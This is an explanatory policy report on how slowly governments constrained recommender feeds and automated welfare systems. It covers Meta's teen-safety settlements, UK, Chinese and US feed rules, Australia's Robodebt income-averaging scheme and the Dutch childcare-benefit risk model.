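State governments can ask courts to order changes to a platform as well as damages. On 24 March 2026, the day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms. On 6 August, to address the harm, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to limit under-18s to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. Huamani and Schuettler (2026) reported in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that the order covers only children in New Mexico and sets no deadline, and that Meta said it would appeal.

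The order did not touch ranking. rawveg (2026), in *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars*, a blog post that goes through the ruling closely, quotes the judge as granting "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms". The same judge had rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because the state's case was about design. (New Mexico's $25 billion judgment against Meta in October 2026 was about privacy, according to PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026).)

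A larger case ended on 26 August 2026, eight days into a trial in Oakland. Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to about $17 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes for under-18s, which include:

- a limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 am, both of which only a parent can lift
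- no notifications at night or during school hours by default
- no counts of likes or reactions
- the option of a feed that is not personalised.

About $5 billion of the money depends on Meta's competitors accepting similar terms and payments. If they do, the daily limit falls to one hour.

Under the deal, teenagers still get a personalised feed unless they or their parents choose otherwise. Jennifer King of Stanford University told Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, that the deal does not address infinite scroll. A critic quoted by Techopedia said the states had gone to trial demanding the removal of infinite scroll, autoplay and algorithms trained on children's data, and that "none of those removals made the deal". Some of this criticism is a little harsh, because a two-hour limit is a real change to the product and stops teenagers from scrolling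 once they reach it.

The settlement also provides for an independent auditor, who can examine Meta's systems, raw data and internal documents and report to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it. The auditor's other recommendations are not binding, and the public will probably never see the reports. This arrangement applies to only one company, but it is the closest the United States has come to effective oversight of a feed. It came almost 20 years after News Feed launched (September 2006 to August 2026).

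Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, considers such deals a way for states to get what the First Amendment would stop them from imposing by law, with no chance for users to object. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, drew nearly the opposite conclusion, telling Bansal and Hendrix that Meta, by asking a court to approve the changes, had admitted that the law can regulate platform design. Keller's worry seems better founded, because a company can agree to things that a court could not have ordered. TikTok's settlement with Alabama a month later has weaker product commitments, by Keller's account, and pays the state another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle too.

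### State laws on children's feeds

Two states had already passed laws that go further on ranking than the settlement does. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, forbids platforms from giving under-18s an "addictive feed" (one that selects posts using data about the user) without a parent's consent. California's SB 976, signed that September, does much the same. Under both laws, a child would get an unpersonalised feed by default, without having to look for the setting.

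New York's law takes effect only 180 days after the state's attorney general finishes writing the rules, and her office did not publish a draft until September 2025. NetChoice, a trade group that represents Meta and Google among others, challenged California's law in court within two months, arguing that choosing posts is speech. A judge declined to block the rules on feeds, but an appeals court suspended them while it considered the case. In September 2025 the appeals court mostly sided with California. It reasoned that a feed that merely responds to a user's past behaviour might not express anything, and that NetChoice had not shown otherwise for feeds in general. Meta, Google and TikTok filed separate lawsuits two months later. In August 2026 Law360's *Meta's $17B Child Safety Deal Puts Heat On Congress To Act* still described the state child safety laws as a largely contested patchwork.

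### Britain after Molly Russell

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, took her own life in November 2017. Her father, Ian Russell, told the BBC in January 2019 what her family had found on her Instagram account, and the case became national news. Within weeks, Instagram promised to ban graphic images of self-harm. In April 2019 the UK government published a plan for a law on online harms.

The inquest did not take place until September 2022. According to evidence given there, Molly had saved, liked or shared 16,300 Instagram posts in her last six months, including 2,100 about depression, self-harm or suicide. Pinterest had emailed her suggestions of "depression pins". The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content". He said algorithms had sometimes led to binges of such material,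 some of which she had not asked for.

This official finding about a recommender came almost five years after the death and covered a single case. It was more specific than most of the research because it was based on the posts one child had seen. A coroner can establish how someone died and write to ministers and companies about the dangers, but can't order a company to change its software.

Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, four and a half years after the government's plan. In that time the country had four prime ministers, and there was a long argument over whether platforms should have to deal with material that is legal but harmful to adults. The government eventually dropped that requirement. Ofcom, the communications regulator, then took another 21 months to consult on and finish the detailed codes. The duties to protect children came into force on 25 July 2025.

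| Starting point | Time until the children's duties, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Molly Russell's death, November 2017 | 7 years 8 months |
| Her father's BBC interview, January 2019 | 6 years 6 months |
| The government's plan, April 2019 | 6 years 3 months |
| The coroner's conclusion, September 2022 | 2 years 10 months |
| The Online Safety Act, October 2023 | 1 year 9 months |

Ofcom's codes require riskier platforms to keep posts that promote suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds, and to make other harmful material, such as violence, less prominent. Ofcom can demand information and impose fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue. British law can name the kinds of post that a feed must not recommend, whereas American plaintiffs have to avoid talking about the kinds of post a feed recommends.

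In October 2025 Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering its questions, and that December it fined a pornography company £1 million over age checks. None of its early fines concerned ranking, but in June 2025 it had proposed that platforms keep posts that might be illegal out of recommendations until someone has checked them.

A test by the Molly Rose Foundation, which Molly's family and friends set up, provides at least a baseline for judging whether the duties work. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the foundation ran accounts on Instagram and TikTok that posed as a 15-year-old girl who had already looked at posts about suicide and depression. It judged more than 95 per cent of the videos that each app then recommended to be harmful. The accounts were built to attract such videos, and the foundation decided for itself what counted as harmful, so the figure is weak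 evidence of what ordinary teenagers see. But if the platforms are complying, repeating the test now should produce a much lower figure.

### China's register and off switch

ByteDance launched Toutiao, a Chinese news app that ranks stories for each reader, in August 2012. In September 2017 the website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published a series of commentaries attacking the app for spreading false and vulgar stories. In April 2018 regulators had Toutiao removed from app stores for three weeks and permanently closed ByteDance's joke-sharing app. ByteDance's founder apologised for content that clashed with "socialist core values" and promised to raise the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The company changed its practice about seven months after the first commentary, without any law on algorithms.

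The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for recommendation algorithms in August 2021, and the final provisions took effect about six months later, on 1 March 2022. They forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction and restrict the use of personal data to charge some customers more. They also require delivery apps to protect workers when assigning orders, and platforms to promote "mainstream values".

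Apps in China must let users turn off personalised recommendations, or see and delete the labels the app has attached to them. Big apps such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, soon added a switch, though often several menus deep. Chinese users gained this right in March 2022, about 17 months before Europeans did in August 2023.

Companies whose algorithms could influence public opinion must also file them with the government within ten working days of launch. They describe what the algorithm does and submit an assessment of its risks. The first public list, in August 2022, had 30 entries. Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, studied the register that year and found that the authorities publish only a short description of each algorithm but ask companies for much more, including the sources of their training data.

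The evidence on enforcement is thin, because outsiders can't see what happens after a company files. Fines under the provisions are at most 100,000 yuan (around $14,000), which is trivial for a company like ByteDance, though the government can also suspend an app. In November 2024 the authorities launched a three-month campaign against feeds that trap users in narrow interests, manipulated trending lists, unfair prices and the treatment of delivery workers. The provisions had covered most of this since 2022, so compliance can't have been very good. In September 2025 regulators punished several platforms, including Weibo and Xiaohongshu, for filling their trending lists with celebrity gossip.

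### Whether faster rules protected people sooner

| Place | Start of the count | First major rule on feeds | Lag | What users got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Toutiao, August 2012 | March 2022 | 9 years 7 months | An off switch |
| European Union | News Feed, September 2006 | August 2023 | 16 years 11 months | A feed without profiling, if they choose it |
| United Kingdom | News Feed, September 2006 | July 2025 | 18 years 10 months | For children, a duty to filter out some harmful posts |
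| United States | News Feed, September 2006 | August 2026, for Meta only | 19 years 11 months | For teenagers, time limits and an optional unpersonalised feed |

China was first. Even before the 2022 provisions, its regulators could make ByteDance change what it recommended within months when the complaint was about politics or taste, the government's main concerns. Protections for users took longer and were weaker. An off switch for recommendations helps people who know about it and want a plainer feed, but a teenager who can't stop watching is among the least likely to use it. The American and European options have the same weakness. Britain was slower than China, but its duties apply to children's feeds without the child having to do anything.

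Strict limits on children may not work well either. Since September 2021 Douyin has restricted registered users under 14 to 40 minutes a day, far less than Meta's two hours. No good public data show how many children get round this with an adult's account. The closest evidence comes from video games, which China limited to 90 minutes on most days for under-18s in 2019. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed billions of hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming became less common afterwards. Their data did not identify which players were children, so a fall among children alone could have gone unnoticed. Meta's time limits will also depend on whether the company can tell who is under 18, and the settlement gives it a year to show that it can.

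## Robodebt: automated welfare debts in Australia

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated system, nicknamed Robodebt, to identify welfare recipients it had supposedly overpaid and to demand the money back. The system claimed unlawful debts from about 433,000 people, including some who had reported their income correctly. The government ran Robodebt itself, whereas credit scores, trading software and social media feeds belong to private companies that governments were slow to constrain. Robodebt's method of calculating debts broke an existing law, so the difficulty of writing new rules does not explain the delay in stopping it.

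### How income averaging produced false debts

Since July 2010, the law had required Centrelink, the agency that pays Australian welfare benefits, to apply its income tests fortnight by fortnight, and recipients reported their earnings on the same schedule. The tax office's records showed only how much an employer had paid someone over a year or a period of employment, not how much the person had earned in any particular fortnight.

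The judge who approved the first settlement with Robodebt's victims, Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, described how the system turned these records into debts:

1. Software took a person's income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the fortnights it covered, and compared the result with what the person had told Centrelink.
2. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct the income by a deadline.
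3. If the person did not reply, or could not prove when they had earned the money, the system treated the evenly spread income as real.
4. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and sent a demand for the difference.

Spreading the income evenly is called income averaging. When the tax record covers a full year, it means dividing the year's pay by 26.

Suppose a worker named Leah earns A$26,000 between July and December, the first half of the Australian financial year. She then loses her job, earns nothing from January to June, and claims a benefit. Her employer's tax record shows the A$26,000 as income for the whole year. For simplicity, suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight.

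| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| What Leah earned | A$2,000 | Nothing |
| Her income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None, as she did not claim | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | Irrelevant | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,850. Leah told Centrelink the truth and owes nothing.

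Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have casual or seasonal work. Students were also at risk. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the later public inquiry, pointed out in The Conversation that the academic and tax years don't coincide. A student who finished a degree in November and then started a full-time job could have part of the new salary counted as income for the months of study.

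Recipients had to disprove the debts themselves. Some debts went back to the 2010–11 financial year, and many people struggled to get payslips from employers they had left years earlier. The government could take the money from tax refunds or bank accounts, and it also used private debt collectors. About 381,000 of the 433,000 people, or 88 per cent, paid at least part of a debt that the government had no legal basis to claim.

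### From the first legal advice to the Amato case, 2014 to 2019

The Department of Human Services ran Centrelink and proposed the scheme. A separate department, Social Services, was responsible for the law on benefits. In late 2014 its lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with that law, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. At the same time, policy staff warned that debts calculated by averaging might be wrong.

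The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with the power to compel testimony, established how the plan went ahead despite this advice. On 20 February 2015 Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed a briefing that noted the scheme would need a change in the law. By 3 March officials had drafted a proposal for Cabinet that left out averaging. It stated that no legislation was needed and that the way of calculating overpayments would not change.

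A pilot began in April 2015. In May the government announced a package of welfare measures that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme. The full scheme started around 1 July. Staff did much of the work in the first year, but in 2016 an online version automated most of it. By the end of that year the system was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many cases as staff had previously handled in a year. By December the scheme was facing heavy public criticism.

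In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, recommended improvements but did not call for an end to averaging. In June a Senate committee found a serious lack of procedural fairness, questioned whether the scheme was legal and recommended suspending it. The government kept it going. Services Australia's staff guide, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, lists four names that the programme had before it ended.

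The first challenge in the Federal Court came in February 2019, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Learning from the failures of Robodebt*. Legal Aid's client, Madeleine Masterton, argued that her debt was unlawful. The government cancelled the debt before a judge could rule, so her case could no longer test whether averaging was lawful. Legal Aid also represented Deanna Amato. On 27 November 2019, the government consented to a court declaration that her debt was invalid because averaged tax data was not enough to establish that she owed it. About a week earlier, it had announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone.

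| Date | Event | Time since July 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers doubt that averaging is legal | Before deployment |
| July 2015 | Deployment, after a pilot from April | |
| December 2016 | Heavy public criticism: first documented harm | 1 year 5 months |
| April 2017 | Ombudsman's report | 1 year 9 months |
| June 2017 | Senate committee recommends suspension | 1 year 11 months |
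| February 2019 | Masterton goes to court | 3 years 7 months |
| November 2019 | Averaging ends; Amato declaration | 4 years 4 months |
| June 2021 | Court approves the first settlement | 5 years 11 months |
| July 2023 | Royal Commission reports | 8 years |
| June 2026 | Court approves the second settlement | 10 years 11 months |

The lag from deployment to the end of income averaging is about a year shorter if counted from the online version in 2016. It is 2 years 11 months (December 2016 to November 2019) if counted from the first documented harm.

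The fortnightly income test was five years old when the scheme began, which fits Dickinson's argument that existing law usually covers new technology. But the test did not constrain the system until the government had to defend averaging in court, so November 2019 is the fairest date for the first binding rule. It is also a reasonable date for effective oversight of averaging, since the lawsuits forced the government to abandon the method. The declaration covered one debt and did not apply to automated decisions elsewhere in government.

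### Why the warnings did not work

The commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then. The scheme continued for almost three more years, so a lack of warning can't explain most of the delay. A warning through any of at least three official channels could have stopped the scheme.

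**Legal advice.** The commission found that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" in 2015 by not asking why the need for new legislation had disappeared from the proposal. He "rejected completely" this finding (The New Daily, *Scott Morrison rejects findings he misled government during Robodebt inception*, 2023). Ministers approved the scheme based on a document that left out both the averaging method and the doubt about its legality. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised Social Services that averaging was unlawful, but the department left that advice in draft. The commission later recommended that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not.

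**Tribunal decisions.** People could appeal a debt to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. By 30 May 2017 the tribunal had rejected income averaging about 29 times. Each decision applied only to the person who had appealed, and the tribunal generally did not publish its first-stage decisions on benefits, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily learn of them. The government could therefore accept defeat in each case and keep averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal to a court, where a loss would have been public and harder to ignore. Murphy wrote that the government could have avoided much of the hardship by following the decisions or appealing them.

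When the Ombudsman's office investigated in 2017, Social Services did not give it the 2014 legal advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or tried to, by leaving out the advice. The official also falsely suggested that the other department had changed its plans for averaging in response to the early concerns.

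According to The Canberra Times, the royal commission also criticised the acting Ombudsman for neither getting outside legal advice nor recommending that anyone else do so. It found that by not addressing legality, the Ombudsman's report gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy". Ministers could then cite an independent investigation that had recommended only improvements. Even with legal advice, however, the Ombudsman could only have made recommendations, and the government ignored the Senate committee when it questioned the scheme's legality that June.

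The commission also found that Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, had abused his power by using information about welfare recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Tudge rejected this finding.

Publishing the tribunal's decisions would probably have helped most. An Ombudsman depends on officials to hand over documents, and Cabinet depends on them to describe a proposal honestly. A lawyer who could read 29 decisions against income averaging would not have needed help from the departments, and might have brought a case like Amato's well before 2019.

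### Refunds, settlements and differing totals

In May 2020 the government promised to refund everything people had paid on debts calculated wholly or partly by averaging. Refunds began that July, and the government reduced unpaid debts of this kind to zero. The law firm Gordon Legal had started a class action in November 2019. The government contested it until the first day of the trial a year later, then agreed to pay another A$112 million, mostly as interest for the time it had held people's money. A judge approved the settlement and legal costs in June 2021. After those costs, the payments averaged about A$260 per person.

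In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that officials or ministers had known the scheme was unlawful, and suggested that a "stuff-up" was usually more likely than a conspiracy. The royal commission, which sat from 2022 to 2023, then released thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. In September 2024 two members of the class action applied to appeal against the first settlement. They wanted to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

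The government settled again in 2025, for up to A$548.5 million. The judge, Beach (2026), approved this second settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. He called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration" and thought the case against the government was particularly strong for the period from 2017. He did not have to decide whether any official had broken the law. In 2021, the court could judge only the evidence before it, which left out much of what the departments knew.

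About 116,000 people had registered for the new settlement by March 2026. Those who had paid an averaged debt can take A$1,750 without proving loss, or ask for an individual assessment and perhaps receive more. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. The last payments should arrive by the end of July 2028, almost nine years after averaging ended in November 2019.

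News reports and official statements give quite different totals for the scheme, mainly because they count different things. The figures below come from the two court judgments.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| A$1.7 billion | Savings that the government forecast in 2015 |
| At least A$1.763 billion | Unlawful debts, claimed from about 433,000 people |
| A$751 million | The part of those debts that about 381,000 people had paid |
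| About 648,000 people | Everyone in the first class action, including about 202,000 who were not eligible for money |
| A$112 million | The first settlement, shared by about 394,000 people |
| Up to A$548.5 million | The second settlement, of which up to A$475 million is compensation |

The forecast savings and the unlawful debts are similar only by coincidence. Centrelink calculated the debts of most of the 202,000 ineligible people from their own payslips or bank statements rather than by averaging.

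The best figure for the number of people with unlawful debts is 433,000. Other common figures are less precise. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, which may include people who received letters or debts that did not depend on averaging. Victoria Legal Aid counts more than half a million debts, but one person could have several.

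Refunds and settlements total about A$1.4 billion. Santow and Sacher (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, put the cost of redress to taxpayers at about A$2 billion. That figure is plausible only if it includes other items, such as the cost of running the refund programme or some of the debts the government cancelled. The A$751 million in refunds is not really a cost of redress, because the government had no right to that money.

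### Stopping averaging without changing the law

The government could end income averaging in 2019 without legislation because Parliament had never authorised the practice. But Australia still had no general law on how federal agencies automate decisions, so the next system might go wrong in much the same way.

In July 2023 the royal commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Agencies that automate decisions would have to say so in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. It also recommended that the government consider creating a body to monitor and audit automated systems.

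The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations that November, fully or in principle. The commission's list has 57 because it includes an unnumbered proposal to end the automatic secrecy of Cabinet documents. As iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* noted, the government had agreed to consider a framework, a promise it could keep without passing any legislation.

Progress since then has been slow. A public consultation ran from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025, and the Attorney-General's Department summarised the responses seven months later in *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026, three years after the commission's report, six ministers, including Rowland and Wells, listed a framework to "better regulate" automated decisions in federal agencies among the government's priorities for AI safety in *AI Consumer safety priorities*. They made the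 attorney-general responsible for the framework but set no date.

On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill. It would require agencies to assess the risks before automating significant decisions, and to tell people when a computer has made a decision about them and why. A human would have to be able to override the results of high-risk systems. The Ombudsman would oversee a public register of systems and could audit them.

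The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is working on one of its own, according to the Kyabram Free Press, a local newspaper in Victoria. A spokesperson for the attorney-general told the paper that the department was still consulting. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a website that tracks parliament, lists the bill as before parliament and records no stage after 7 September, the day Chaney introduced it. The page lists five earlier bills under her name, of which four have been dropped from the parliamentary agenda and one is still pending.

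Agencies have continued to automate. At least 23 used automated decisions by January 2026, but only four said so explicitly on their websites. In aged care, an automated tool decided people's funding for most of a year, and staff could not override it even when they thought it was wrong. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes how, after complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, the government let staff correct results, but only those that were "clearly incorrect". Chaney was promoting her own bill, but her account suggests a much faster response than Robodebt's four years and four months. That may be because officials and senators remembered Robodebt, or because older people are harder for a government to ignore.

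In August 2026 Parliament also passed changes to the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for disabled people. Under them, an automated process will help determine what each person receives. Santow and Sacher had warned in June that the bill allowed automated decisions in a sensitive area with very few safeguards.

Australia has made some smaller changes. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells departments that they need express legal authority for a system that makes decisions under an Act. This advice is sound, but departments see it when they ask for new legislation to be drafted, so it may not have reached Robodebt's designers, who told Cabinet that they needed no new legislation. From 10 December 2026, a change to privacy law will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds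 of significant decisions their software makes using personal information (Gliddon and Pollock, 2026, *OAIC seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation*).

Chaney's bill might not have stopped Robodebt. The departments would have written their own risk assessment, and they had already left the legal problem out of a Cabinet proposal. The Ombudsman would have been the auditor, and an official misled that office in 2017. The duty to explain decisions looks more useful. If Centrelink had stated in every letter that it had divided a year's pay by 26, people like Leah could have seen the mistake themselves, and lawyers could have challenged the method sooner.

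## Wrongful fraud accusations in the Netherlands and Michigan

In 2013, two years before Robodebt, the Dutch tax authority and the US state of Michigan each began using new software to look for errors and fraud in benefit claims. The Dutch software selected claims for officials to check. Michigan's software, called MiDAS, could find people guilty of fraud and fine them without an official reviewing the case. Both governments wrongly treated thousands of people as fraudsters, but software caused much more of the harm in Michigan.

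### How the Dutch model chose whom to check

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit, which covers part of the cost of nurseries and childminders. The tax authority's benefits office pays it in advance and does most of its checking later. Around 2013 the public learned that a criminal gang had exploited this system by bringing people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses, claiming benefits in their names and sending them home with a little cash.

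The office introduced its risk-classification model for childcare and rent benefits that April. The Dutch finance ministry later explained to parliament how it worked (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Staff trained the model on thousands of past claims that officials had judged correct or incorrect. It learned which features were more common among the incorrect ones, gave each feature a weight and combined them into a score between 0 and 1. For childcare claims, the features included income, debts to the office, the number of children, whether the parent had a partner, and the distance from home to the childcare. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of claims scored below 0.2.

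Each month, before the office paid out, officials reviewed as many of the highest-scoring new claims and changes to existing claims as they had time for. They did not know a claim's score or the reasons for it. A parent with a new claim received nothing until the review ended, which sometimes took months. Officials asked for any missing papers, and a parent who did not send them, or whose papers the office failed to record properly, could lose the benefit.

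One of the features was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The ministry said it was included because of the Bulgarian fraud and because, in officials' experience, foreign applicants made more mistakes. Not being Dutch raised a person's score, though never enough on its own to trigger a review. A deputy ombudsman questioned this in 2013 and concluded that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. The office removed nationality from the childcare model in October 2018, because it no longer helped to predict errors, and from the rent model after April 2019.

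Foreign parents who live lawfully in the Netherlands can claim childcare benefit just as Dutch parents can, but the model checked only whether a person was Dutch, not whether their residence was lawful. Partly for this reason, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ruled in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (July 2020) that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The authority found that the office could have used less intrusive information.

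Nationality also affected the score indirectly. Another feature was the time since a person had received a Dutch citizen number, which the office's documents described as a way to tell how long someone had been in the country. Credit scorecards use similar proxies. The Ministerie van Financiën (2022) compared the roughly 79,000 people whom officials reviewed between 2014 and 2019 with everyone who received the benefits. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those reviewed.

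Some of this imbalance has an innocent explanation, because people on low incomes receive the largest benefits and so can make costlier errors. But the model learned mainly from claims that officials had chosen to check, and its training data later included claims it had selected itself. If officials had checked foreigners' claims more closely before 2013, they would have found more errors in them, and the model would have learned to flag more such claims for review. Staff also added some randomly chosen claims to that data over the years, which would have reduced this problem. The ministry conceded that it could not rule out bias.

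### Which harm came from the model

Most of the parents' losses resulted from how officials and courts interpreted the law. Suppose a parent, Nadia, has childcare costs of €12,000 a year. She is entitled to €10,000 in benefit and must pay the other €2,000 herself, but she pays only €1,900. If her benefit were reduced in proportion to the shortfall, she would owe about €83. Under the "all or nothing" rule that the office applied until October 2019, she would have lost her right to any benefit and had to repay the full €10,000 because she had not paid all her costs.

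If the office also decided that Nadia had acted with intent or gross negligence, it could refuse to let her pay in instalments. At times it automatically applied this label to anyone whose debt exceeded a certain amount. A parent could therefore be suspected of fraud just because the all-or-nothing rule had left them with a large debt.

The model made it more likely that people like Nadia would face this treatment, since paying only a small contribution of one's own often raised the score considerably. The best figures are in Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits office itself that two outside professors checked:

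- The model selected almost 93,000 claims, about 67,000 for rent benefit and 26,000 for childcare benefit.
- Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of cases.
- They applied the intent or gross negligence label to 3,085 of the childcare claims, or about 12 per cent.
- Of the more than 80,000 people selected, the government has recognised about 5,500 as victims of the wider scandal.

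The 60 to 70 per cent figure is weak evidence that the model was good at finding incorrect claims, because officials could stop a benefit over a missing document or a small unpaid bill.

For the study, staff also compared 1,200 of these files with 1,200 from other checks to see whether officials treated people more harshly if the model had selected them. They found the handling much the same, and often poor, in both groups. The law required the office to send a reminder before it stopped a benefit, but when childcare claimants didn't fully answer a first letter, officials sent a reminder to only 71 of 221 people in the model's group and 14 of 197 in the other. However, officials more often marked people in the model's group for a manual check of every future claim.

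Dienst Toeslagen concluded that there was no sign of harsher treatment. That seems right for childcare benefit, but the comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable. Everyone in both groups had also already attracted suspicion, so the study can't show that being selected did no harm. If officials treated almost everyone they checked harshly, the model still helped determine whom they checked, and it disproportionately selected people with little money and no Dutch passport.

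### From the Ombudsman's report to the government's resignation

The case that brought the scandal to light began with inquiries into a childminding agency, not with the model. In July 2014 the benefits office decided to stop childcare benefit for about 232 families who used the agency. A fraud team had visited 20 childminders and inspected the agency's books, but neither inquiry had reached a conclusion about any individual family. The office stopped all the payments from 1 September and asked for evidence afterwards.

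Many families could then no longer pay the childminder, according to *Geen powerplay maar fair play*, a report for the National Ombudsman (van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017). The benefits office reasoned that these families had not paid their full costs for 2014, and demanded back the benefit for January to August as well. It did not tell parents which papers were missing, so they could hardly argue their case. Parents filed 390 objections, and the office missed the legal deadline for answering 41 per cent of them, by 18 months on average.

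The Ombudsman published the report on 9 August 2017 and recommended an apology and compensation. The office treated the affair as an isolated case. Nextens reported that the Ombudsman had to ask for redress again after the Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, ruled in favour of one of the families.

Officials had known of the problem much earlier. In August 2013, staff at the social affairs ministry warned that full repayment was a harsh penalty for parents who had not understood the rules. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the benefits office, wrote a memo saying the office had wronged the 232 families and should compensate them. According to NL Times' *Top officials lied in childcare allowance scandal investigation* (2021), the memo became public by chance in October 2020, after questions from member of parliament Pieter Omtzigt.

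The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, also received bad information. It began investigating after a tip-off in April 2017. That July the tax authority wrote that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the head of the benefits office admitted that this was incorrect or incomplete. The office had stopped using the model by the time Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published its findings in July 2020, more than three years after the tip-off.

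In October 2019 the Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law, which it had upheld for years, and ruled that parents could keep a proportionate share of the benefit. The office stopped using the model that November because it needed the staff who reviewed its selections to deal with a growing backlog of objections and complaints, not because anyone had found it discriminatory. The office shut the model down for good in July 2020 because the model did not comply with EU data protection law.

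On 17 December 2020, the Dutch House of Representatives published *Unprecedented injustice*, the report of a parliamentary inquiry. The report blamed parliament for an inflexible law, the tax authority for treating mistakes as fraud, and the administrative courts for years of rulings harsher than the law required. It concluded that "parents never had a chance". The inquiry's remit did not cover risk profiles that used nationality, so the report contains little about the model. News stories that describe the whole affair as an algorithm scandal go further than the inquiry did.

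Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021, 29 days after the report. An election was already due in March, and Rutte's party won it.

The Dutch data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million in December 2021 for unlawful use of nationality data. In April 2022 it added a fine of €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, which the tax authority had shut down in February 2020. Both practices had ended by the time the authority imposed the fines, which one part of the state paid to another.

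That month the ministry also told parliament that staff had shared the model's scores more widely than it had previously said, adding them to files in some fraud investigations, including those by the same kind of team that had pursued the 232 families. The accounting firm PwC found in 2023 that sharing the scores with other agencies had not directly led to cuts in benefits.

### Compensation in the Netherlands

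In December 2020 the government promised every affected parent €30,000, with more for those who could show larger losses (Dienst Toeslagen's *Catshuis Childcare Benefit Scheme*). It chose a flat sum to avoid a slow assessment of each case, and expected that sum to be enough for more than half of the parents.

In February 2024, many Dutch parents were still waiting for effective compensation, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). One couple were still trying to get their children back from foster care. In December 2024, the Dutch government had still not decided whether people selected by the model should receive anything for that reason alone.

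A second parliamentary inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), looked at fraud policy more widely and warned that the same thing "could happen again tomorrow". It found that members of parliament and journalists had helped push for the tough policy. The benefits office is again developing a model to select rent benefit claims for checks. By late 2024 it was running a second pilot and planned to finish assessing the model's effects on privacy and human rights before using it routinely.

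### SyRI, a system with its own law

The Dutch government had a second risk-profiling system, System Risk Indication (SyRI), which had an explicit legal basis from 2014. It combined tax, benefits, housing and other records from different public bodies and flagged people who might be committing fraud. Municipalities and agencies could ask the social affairs ministry to run it on a particular neighbourhood.

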